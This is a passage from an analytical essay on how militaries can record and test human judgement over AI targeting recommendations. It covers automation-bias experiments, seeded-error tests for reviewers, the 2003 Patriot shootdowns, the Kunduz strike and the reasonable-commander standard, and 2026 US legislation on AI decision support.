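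When the robot disagreed, 135 students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 adults in an online version did so 67.3 per cent of the time. The students reversed their decision to kill or spare 61.9 per cent of the time, and the online group 66.7 per cent. The students had been right in 72.1 per cent of trials before they heard from the robot, but when it disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their revised answers were right. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

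Participants could not look at the symbol again, so the experiment shows how easily people abandon an uncertain memory, but not that they would ignore a document that contradicted the machine. Those who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, and the online group rated the robots as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to model real target identification. A commander with a phone, an image archive and time to use them has more information than the participants did.

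In an earlier and much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people advice they could check. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports that 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the experimenters described either adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could change their answers after receiving the advice.

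People with a moderate background in AI switched most often, in 25 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the middle group switched most because people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. But the switching rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who switched from a wrong answer to a right one made good use of the AI, so the rate measures the AI's influence and not people's mistakes.

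Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Because the participants were professionals doing a version of their own job, the result is more worrying for imagery analysts than any finding from students.

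### Cadets, officers and newer tests

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they analysed good and bad advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

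Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model of only the rounds in which it was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also responded more to the stated quality of the advice, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

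This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training made the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but it can't separate the effect of West Point from the kind of person who goes there.

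Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably far too high, because they counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, and the number of rounds suggests that they included those in which the AI and the cadet already agreed. (Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI, which gives about 524 easy rounds with AI. The analysis has 516.) A cadet who chose the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting correct advice. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and kept that answer would count as correctly rejecting its advice. A force that analyses its own logs could easily make this error if it records changes of mind but not first answers.

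In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Participants received guidance that was wrong half the time and came from either an AI or, supposedly, other people. Each face appeared with correct guidance for some participants and incorrect guidance for others. This avoids another common problem, because an unusually hard face could not distort the comparison. One team member works at the British defence ministry's science laboratory.

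On average, participants followed 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart (d′ = 0.90), but still followed 43 per cent of the incorrect guidance. The average response bias (c) was −0.28, which shows a tendency to follow the guidance. Pearson and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to call faces real, but they defined a hit as a right answer with correct guidance and a false alarm as a wrong answer with incorrect guidance. In both cases, the participant did what the guidance said.

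Whether the guidance came from an AI or from people made no significant difference. But among those who received AI guidance, people with a more positive attitude to AI tended to have a lower d′. Those who said they had always used the guidance followed it in only about 50 of 80 cases, so an officer's statement about how far he or she relies on the software is a weak substitute for a test.

A military field study lasted much longer, but the choices it tested had no right answers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, in almost equal shares for the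 robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

Advice clearly influenced the cadets, but the study had no comparison group that answered the question three times without advice, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds anyway. Since either choice might be defensible, the result also can't show whether the cadets accepted bad advice. It does suggest that the order in which a commander hears two sound arguments could affect the decision, so the log should record that order.

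Evidence about serving officers mostly concerns their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems that differed in purpose, performance and oversight. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left some human control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But officers with sensible views about which systems deserve trust could still miss a wrong label on a night shift. Neither the survey nor the published results of the Air Force's DASH trials show whether officers catch such errors.

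### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado bomber, killing its crew of two. The battery had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching object was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A Patriot radar also mistakenly tracked an American F-16 near Najaf. The F-16's pilot fired first and disabled the battery, but nobody on the ground was hurt, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported.

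The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot missile system a "substantial success" that had apparently destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. But it found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed "very poorly" and that batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. SpaceNews reported that the panel thought the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel wrote that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled nobody had fixed it.

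Of the 11 objects that the Patriots apparently shot down, two (18 per cent) were allied aircraft, a terrible record for a system that operators were supposed to supervise. To calculate the crews' catch rate, an investigator would also need to know how often the system flagged a friendly aircraft as a target and the crew held fire. The published summaries of the two shootdowns would look the same whether crews had refused 50 such targets, and so caught 50 of 52 mistakes (96 per cent), or had refused none and caught no mistakes.

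Automation bias, though often cited, explains only part of the case, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence to check against what its equipment showed. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and found that the battery had fired in perceived self-defence under existing procedures. More authority would not have helped the crew much without a link to someone who knew where the Tornado was.

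Procedures also affect whether operators catch errors. Horowitz and Kahn point to an established practice of leaving the Patriot on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues argue that if operators trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following their force's rules, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with the operators' bias. More distrust of the software would not always help. The crew of the Vincennes believed they were tracking a descending fighter, but their own system's data showed that the aircraft, an airliner, was climbing.

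### Planting known errors

The missing Patriot figure is one that a force can obtain in advance. A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place among recommendations to see whether reviewers catch it. A good test for targeting staff might run as follows:

1. Testers choose old cases in which the truth is known, such as buildings that troops later entered.
2. They prepare two versions of each case. In one, the recommendation is right. In the other it is wrong, and the evidence of the mistake is somewhere the reviewer can find it.
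3. Each reviewer gets only one version of any case, mixed with ordinary work, and doesn't know which cases contain errors.
4. The system logs the reviewer's first view, the sources opened, the decision and the reason.
5. Testers count both the errors caught and the sound recommendations rejected, then show the reviewer the results.

In the warehouse case, one version of the archive would hold a recent picture of rocket crates at the loading dock, and the other a picture of bakery vans. If reviewers who see the vans approve the strike as often as those who see the crates, the group has failed the counterfactual test, because the facts made no difference to its decisions. Mixing sound and faulty versions across cases also reveals reviewers who have learned to reject any target with old imagery, because they will reject strikes on real weapons stores too.

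The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the software makes. They could include an out-of-date label, a high score in an unfamiliar landscape, a summary that drops an analyst's "probably", or a good option missing from the list. Testers should report each type separately, because an overall figure of 50 per cent could hide the fact that a team caught nine in ten misread vehicles but almost none of the missing options.

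Airports test screeners during live work with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught one. The EDPS recommends the method as a way to keep overseers alert. It is safe at airports because a screener who misses a fictional gun lets through a harmless suitcase. In a live targeting queue, a reviewer who missed a planted error, such as a bakery labelled as a military target, would have approved a real strike, and only another safeguard, which might also fail, would prevent it. Reviewers who suspected a test might also reject a genuine warning that troops were about to come under attack. Forces should therefore plant errors only in exercises and replayed cases, on a system with no connection to weapons.

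### How many errors a test needs

A reviewer who misses one planted error may have been unlucky. If the true catch rate is p, the probability of missing all of n independent errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest catch rate that is still reasonably compatible with catching nothing:

highest plausible catch rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 errors, this is about 14 per cent. The same sum in reverse shows what a perfect score proves.

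| Planted errors | If the reviewer catches none, the catch rate is below | If the reviewer catches all, the catch rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

Scores near the middle of the range are less precise than scores near either end. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate from about 27 to 73 per cent, so a force shouldn't rank individual officers on a test of this size. All limits are at 95 per cent confidence.

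Larger tests take a lot of time. If two in every 100 cases contain a planted error, a reviewer must check 1,000 cases to encounter 20 errors, which takes 100 hours at six minutes per case. Testers could plant errors more often, but reviewers would start to expect them. Pooling results takes less time from each reviewer. If 50 reviewers each face 20 errors, the test produces 1,000 results, enough for a good estimate of the unit's average but not of any one person's ability. Twenty copies of the same mistake are also a much weaker test than 20 different mistakes, because a reviewer who knows how to spot that mistake will catch every copy.

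An investigator of a real strike can use the result to set better starting odds. Suppose a unit's reviewers catch 30 per cent of planted errors about the age of evidence. The investigator might then start with a 30 per cent chance that the commander judged that point in the warehouse case, instead of an arbitrary 50 per cent. A typed reason with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the chance to 77 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if the investigator had started at 50. The catch rate is only a rough guide, because someone can weigh the evidence carefully and still miss a mistake.

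### Gaming the numbers

If a headquarters rewards reviewers for reaching a number, they will find ways to reach it. For example, if it requires them to reject at least 5 per cent of recommendations, a busy officer can meet the quota by rejecting every twentieth one, as Reviewer B would. Scoring reviewers on the correct recommendations they reject, as well as the errors they catch, removes the benefit of rejecting recommendations this way.

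A good score on seeded errors is harder to fake, but it can be done. Reviewers may warn each other that a test is under way, or learn to recognise planted cases by their unusually tidy file names. A unit that runs its own test and wants a good score can also plant errors that anyone would spot. An outside team should choose the cases, keep them secret and publish how difficult they were, for example by reporting how many of the errors reviewers caught working without the AI.

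That comparison also helps to avoid misjudging why reviewers miss errors. Suppose they catch 40 per cent of errors when they see the AI's recommendation. If they catch 45 per cent without it, the evidence was hard to interpret. If they catch 90 per cent without it, the recommendation is suppressing judgement they are able to exercise.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Outside a test, a force rarely knows which recommendations were wrong, because it seldom learns what was in the buildings it struck or spared. Holbrook and colleagues add that if a force assumes the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise, its records will make both the software and the reviewers look more accurate than they are.

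Two people can provide a partial check by reviewing the same cases without knowing each other's answers. EDPS describes this arrangement as a way to reduce the influence of the first opinion. It also allows an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose one analyst finds 30 errors that later checks confirm, and another finds 20, of which 10 are the same. The second analyst found a third of the errors the first one found. If the second analyst also found a third of all the errors, there were about 60 in total. Together the analysts found 40, so they both missed about 20.

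The real number of errors is probably higher, because both analysts will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. If both relied on the same mislabelled database, they would agree on a mistake and the estimate would not include it. Reviewing a random sample of past decisions has a more serious limit. As EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened by the time anyone finds the error.

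### From exercise to combat

A catch rate from an exercise also doesn't carry over directly to war, because staff in an exercise expect tricks. Many experiments also contain far more bad advice than a working system would produce. Half the advice was bad in Pearson's study, as were 12 of 40 suggestions in the later part of the mammogram experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may therefore be less ready for a bad one than the participants in these experiments were.

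Fatigue is another difference. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested how well people detected undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert, but their detection with it held up as they grew tired. However, they also became more confident in their false alarms. The warehouse commander was 11 hours into a shift, so a note reading "certain" would deserve less weight than one written in the first hour.

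Real stakes could also make people more careful. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies, so they seem to have resisted advice to kill somewhat more than advice to spare, even in a simulation. It is unknown whether they would still do so with a superior shouting for more targets. A force can narrow the gap between tests and operations by running tests late in long shifts, with full queues and few AI errors, and by comparing opening times and sources consulted in the tests with those from operations. If reviewers open the image archive in 80 per cent of test cases and 15 per cent of real ones, their test scores are weak evidence of how they perform in operations.

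### What training records add

Besides proof of attendance, a useful training record includes the software version, the kinds of error the trainee faced, how many errors they caught, how many sound recommendations they rejected, and what the instructors did about the result. EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias. A record that lists only successful demonstrations would be a bad sign.

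In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI switched to its advice more often than those with almost none. The survey compared different people, so it doesn't prove that a little training makes anyone more trusting. But the Army can't assume that its eight-hour Maven course makes operators better at catching errors. It could find out by testing them before and after the course.

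An update to the AI system can also make a reviewer's training out of date, because it can remove the errors the reviewer learned to spot and introduce new ones. An investigator should therefore compare the system version in the training file with the version in the strike log.

For a single strike, the record mainly helps establish what the person was able to judge. If the warehouse commander had never learned that the 0.87 score ignores the age of the imagery, the commander may have weighed the score in good faith and still misunderstood it. If instead the commander had missed seven of eight errors involving old imagery in a replay test in March, headquarters knew about the weakness, and the file should show who put the commander back on shift and whether anyone had arranged more training first.

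## What military law and policy require

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. They bind all "those who plan or decide upon an attack", not only the person who gives the final approval. So a headquarters that keeps a commander on shift after the commander has missed seven out of eight errors may share legal responsibility for the next one. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, although the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

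Besides verifying the target, attackers must do what is feasible to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

That wording refers to what attackers expect before a strike. If the warehouse strike kills 30 people whom no feasible check would have revealed, the deaths alone don't make it unlawful. But a strike that planners expect to kill 30 people to destroy a few rifles is unlawful even if the street turns out to be empty.

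### The reasonable commander

Judges and military lawyers developed the idea of a reasonable commander, which does not appear in the Protocol, to decide how much an attacker should have known. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because of how the danger had looked to him when he gave the order.

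In 2003 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a more objective test to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a commander can't rely on an honest but mistaken belief that he could easily have corrected, for example with a phone call.

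The Protocol does not require a commander to write down reasons or a force to keep a log, but an investigator needs evidence to apply the standard. In the warehouse case, the screen record helps establish what the commander knew, the archives help establish what the commander should have known, and the source of the deadline helps establish which checks were feasible.

Meeting the legal standard is different from exercising judgement. The duty to verify requires a commander to check the target, so a commander who fails to check can breach it even if the building attacked turns out to contain rockets. With proportionality, someone who never weighed the expected deaths may still reach the decision a reasonable commander would have reached. Lawyers could argue about whether approving an attack this way is lawful, but it would still be mere approval rather than judgement.

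### The Kunduz air strike

On the evening of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, a few kilometres from a German base. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, called for air support, and two American F-15 jets arrived. Their infrared cameras showed many people around the tankers but could not distinguish fighters from villagers.

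Klein relied on an Afghan informant, who told an intelligence officer by phone that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. Klein had the officer check this with the informant at least seven times. The pilots suggested flying low over the crowd first to scatter it, and Klein refused. Shortly before two in the morning, the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. Many of the dead were villagers who had come to collect fuel. Nobody established the exact death toll, but Germany later made payments for 91 people killed and 11 injured.

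German prosecutors closed their criminal investigation of Klein in April 2010. Under German law, the relevant war crime requires an attacker to be certain that the attack will cause disproportionate civilian harm. The prosecutors concluded that Klein had believed there were no civilians at the scene. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation, partly because it considered that Klein could not have recognised that civilians were there.

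Abdul Hanan argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not properly investigated the deaths of his two young sons. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court unanimously found the investigation adequate but did not rule on whether the strike was lawful. Its reasoning is still the best available guide to how judges treat a commander's state of mind. The court did not have to take Klein's word about what he believed, because investigators had recordings of the radio traffic and the thermal images from the jets. The authorities had secured both immediately, and nobody could have tampered with them.

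The seven calls are good evidence that Klein treated the presence of civilians as an open question. A different answer from the informant might well have stopped the attack, which is what the counterfactual test requires. The calls are much weaker evidence that the informant's answer was right. Suppose, for illustration, that an informant is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Seven independent informants would all be wrong only about once in 78,000 cases (0.2⁷), but one informant who repeats the same mistake on every call would still be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

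Klein's refusal of the low pass also depended on that one source. The Protocol requires an effective warning, where circumstances permit, before an attack that may affect civilians, but an officer who believes there are no civilians sees no need for one. A commander who looked at the warehouse's 0.87 score seven times would have done less to check the target than Klein did, because the score could not have changed without new data, while an informant might have given a different answer.

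### Does AI change the standard?

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that AI decision support changes the reasonable-commander standard even though the treaty's wording stays the same. The law assumes that a person weighs each attack in its context. When software produces targets quickly and attaches numbers to them, deference to the numbers and pressure to keep up can weaken the judgement that a court is supposed to assess.

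The standard could also weaken over time. If every commander in a force approves targets with scores above 0.80, an expert witness may tell the court that reasonable commanders do this. The court could then excuse a mistake because every other commander would have made it too, however poor the software was.

Others argue that the standard can be applied to new technology, as it always has been. Commanders relied on radar operators and informants whom they could not fully check, and courts considered whether that reliance was reasonable. The United States has long maintained in international talks that existing law is adequate for new weapons. On this view, AI may make the law stricter in practice. A commander who can get a new satellite picture in minutes has less excuse for using a 14-month-old one than Klein would have had in 2009.

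This is persuasive when the extra information reaches somebody with time to use it. In the warehouse case, the software found the picture of the bakery vans and dropped it. The commander's lawyer could argue that the picture was not reasonably available to the commander. A lawyer for the victims' families could reply that the armed force had it, and that the people who set the filter were among those who planned the attack. The Protocol's wording allows the second argument. That argument would help establish the state's responsibility, but a criminal court would still have to find an individual with the necessary knowledge, and there may be none. Dorsey's concern seems strongest here, because every person in the chain could have acted reasonably on what the software gave them.

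### The reach of Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on human judgement in the use of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

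American officials have defended the flexibility by arguing that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. People have no time to consider each incoming missile that a ship's gun shoots down, so they must exercise judgement earlier, when they decide where and when to switch the gun on. But the same flexibility makes the requirement easy to meet. When Senator Elissa Slotkin used similar wording in a bill, a critic told Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a "loophole" that would probably make the law meaningless.

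The directive also leaves out separate software that ranks targets or courses of action for a commander, though it may cover a targeting aid built into a missile launcher. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think-tank, said planners used to propose a single chain of steps to destroy a given object. Now, he said, they ask AI which targets to attack and with what, and have it build the chains as well. Clark added that conventional planning involved many people with different expertise, whose disagreements acted as a check, whereas the AI's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

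Practice also does not always follow policy. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons with target recognition.

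The directive is about to change. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to Liang. A new version could define human judgement more precisely or weaken the existing requirement, and neither change needs a vote in Congress.

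### Section 1513 and the Senate's rules

Congress has tried to influence the rewrite through the annual defence bill. In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included a section 1513, which would require the Pentagon to update its policies within a year to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The section lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations, so it would cover the warehouse software. Clark called the section a "big change".

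Under section 1513, the Pentagon would have to categorise systems by mission, autonomy, human role and consequences, then set rules for each category. The rules would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability", and cover overrides, training, periodic review, and how to field a system rapidly after a material change to its software or data.

The section doesn't specify what an auditor must be able to find. The Pentagon could comply with a log of software versions and approvals, which would be auditable in a sense but would provide almost no evidence of judgement. It could instead require a fuller record, including the excluded options and the commander's first view. Congress would also learn little about individual decisions. The Pentagon would have to report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or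 suspended, but not on review times, overrides or missed errors.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on 10 June. Liang traces most of its AI provisions to a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier. The committee's version also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force.

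| | House section 1513 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Orders the Pentagon to update its own policy | Puts the requirements into law |
| Human role | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules for intervention and override | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Records | Auditability and traceability, with the details left to the Pentagon | Records of target-selection data and logic |
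| Testing | In proportion to the risk of the mission | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt |

The Senate's requirement for records is the more useful one. "Data and logic" should include the dropped picture of the bakery vans, the six-hour limit and the weights that ranked the strike first. Those records would show the software's part in the decision, but not necessarily what the commander opened or why they agreed.

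Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill comes closer to covering the commander's part. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, it would require records of the decision-making process as well as target selection, for review after an engagement. However, the bill concerns force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. If it applies only to such force, it would miss a case like the warehouse, in which software recommends an ordinary bomb from an ordinary aircraft.

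The Senate text would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses include cases where a crew held fire on a friendly aircraft that the system had marked as hostile, and the number of such cases was missing from the Patriot investigations. The House bill has its own incident programme. An amendment by Representative Sara Jacobs, listed in a package for the House Armed Services Committee, would extend the programme to cover people's inappropriate reliance on AI output. Another amendment in the package would require extra detail on incidents that kill or injure members of the armed services, but its summary does not mention civilians.

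Enforcement may be weak even if the rules pass. The Senate committee assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work as intended, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Michael Klare thought the exceptions in two of the other Senate bills were very strict, but he conceded to Responsible Statecraft that a Pentagon set on evading lawmakers' limits would always manage it. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but find important gaps in the protection of civilians.

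### Where the legislation stands

The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. Both disputes were mainly about the war in Iran, so neither vote is good evidence of what members thought about AI.

According to Oliverio, critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Congress could test that warning if the Pentagon had to record when reviewers opened and decided each request, but section 1513 does not mention these times.

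The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text dated 8 December, still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. Until it becomes law, the committee versions are evidence of what lawmakers have considered but create no duty for a commander or a software supplier.

### British policy and international talks

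Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include human responsibility and an understanding of how systems work. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and document a system's ethical risks throughout its life.

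An investigator could use such documents to find out whether the developers knew that the 0.87 score ignored the age of the imagery, and whether they told anyone. This would help establish who was responsible for a design fault. But because the documents describe only the system, the investigator would still need the decision record to find out how a commander used it in a particular case.

International commitments are vaguer. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, diplomats have negotiated over a draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks' mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Decision support is outside their main subject. The separate UN meeting on military AI discussed it, but the United States did not take part.

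At the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, one of a series on responsible AI in the military domain, about 60 countries endorsed a document stating that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the output of military AI. In its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the REAIM global commission argued for building responsibility into systems from the start. Neither document is binding. An American-led declaration of 2023 is more specific about audits, but it refers to audits by a state's own defence personnel, so an armed force could fully honour that commitment without showing its logs to outsiders.

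Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on more than a decade of work on the loss of meaningful human control over the use of force, including research on Israel's automated tools in Gaza. Campaigners have often favoured prohibition over better records. In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, urged states to adopt moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots.

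A moratorium on targeting software would be harder to define. States would have to decide whether it covered a program that labels vehicles in satellite pictures, or only one that nominates them as targets. Forces would also lose software that might help analysts notice a school. The main attraction of a moratorium is that it would reverse the burden of proof, because before resuming use of the software, a force would have to produce the catch rates and decision records that outsiders now lack.

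### Proof of identity and proof of judgement

In the amendment package for the House Armed Services Committee, Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a pilot programme on "authentication and attribution of human authorization for consequential actions". It would let the Pentagon test commercial technology that strengthens access controls for its computer systems and buildings. The text is about security, although the title suggests a way to prove that a human decided. The programme would be optional and last no more than a year. Title II of the December text, where Jackson's amendment would have placed the programme, does not list it.

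Authentication could establish that the warehouse commander's own card and fingerprint unlocked the console at 16:15:30. This would rule out an intruder, a colleague using an open session or an AI agent acting under the commander's name. The case of the cancelled American research grants shows why this can matter. Officials typed the chairman's signature on letters they sent themselves, and a secure signature would have exposed this at once.

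A fingerprint check gives the same result whether a commander approves without thinking or after spending five minutes on the evidence. An authenticated approval is therefore no better evidence of judgement than an ordinary signature.

Authentication is still necessary, because if investigators can't tell who was at the console, they can't attribute the rest of the record, such as the opened image or the typed reason, to the commander. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that in 2025 the US Army called a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril a "black box", warning that nobody could tell whether unauthorised users had access to applications and data. The Army has apparently dealt with the problem.

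Another of Jacobs's amendments would preserve human command responsibility and require procedures to identify the responsible commander or operator. Unlike a login, those procedures should show which of the four people on the warehouse file had the authority to refuse, though not whether that person used it.

### How long to keep the records

German prosecutors opened their formal investigation of Klein in March 2010, about six months after the strike. The compensation case reached its last ordinary court in 2016, and the judgment in Strasbourg came more than 11 years after the strike. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires logs to be kept for at least six months. That minimum would have run out at about the time the criminal investigation began.

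Some strikes take years to come to light. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public did not learn that their air force was responsible until October 2019. A retention period that starts when someone complains would have been useless if the records no longer existed by then.

The cost of storage is a poor excuse for deleting screen recordings, logs and messages. If these took up 200 megabytes per target for each of four people (an invented figure), the records for the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign would total about 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Raw drone video and satellite archives take far more space, but a force could keep the parts that its staff or software used, along with an index of what else was available.

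A sensible minimum retention period would last as long as a court could still hear a case. Germany has no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, so forces would need to keep strike files indefinitely. They could delete routine records of rejected targets sooner, after using them to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Records about people whom the software wrongly flagged are sensitive, and a force that keeps them forever may be tempted to put the names back on a list.

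### Who may see them

Armed forces have good reasons to classify targeting logs, which reveal what satellites can see and who the informants are, but they can also use classification to hide mistakes. Public-records laws generally exempt secret military information, so the organisation that made a decision usually controls the evidence about it. For example, the Pentagon has withheld its inquiry into the strike on the Minab school.

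American courts may be unwilling to review a military strike. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court declined to consider whether the strike had been a mistake because it regarded this as a political question. The owners of the warehouse could expect the same ruling.

Kunduz shows that outsiders can scrutinise a classified decision. A parliamentary committee in Berlin investigated the strike and questioned Klein, and the judges in Strasbourg gave weight to that public scrutiny. The strike also involved two armed forces, with a German commander and American jets. Allies who share a targeting system need to agree beforehand who keeps which records and who must hand them over.

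The Brennan Center argues that commercial secrecy makes it hard even for the military to inspect algorithms for hidden biases that could lead it to mistake civilians for targets. Military contracts with suppliers should therefore guarantee access to the filters, weights and model versions behind each recommendation, and require suppliers to keep old versions after an update.

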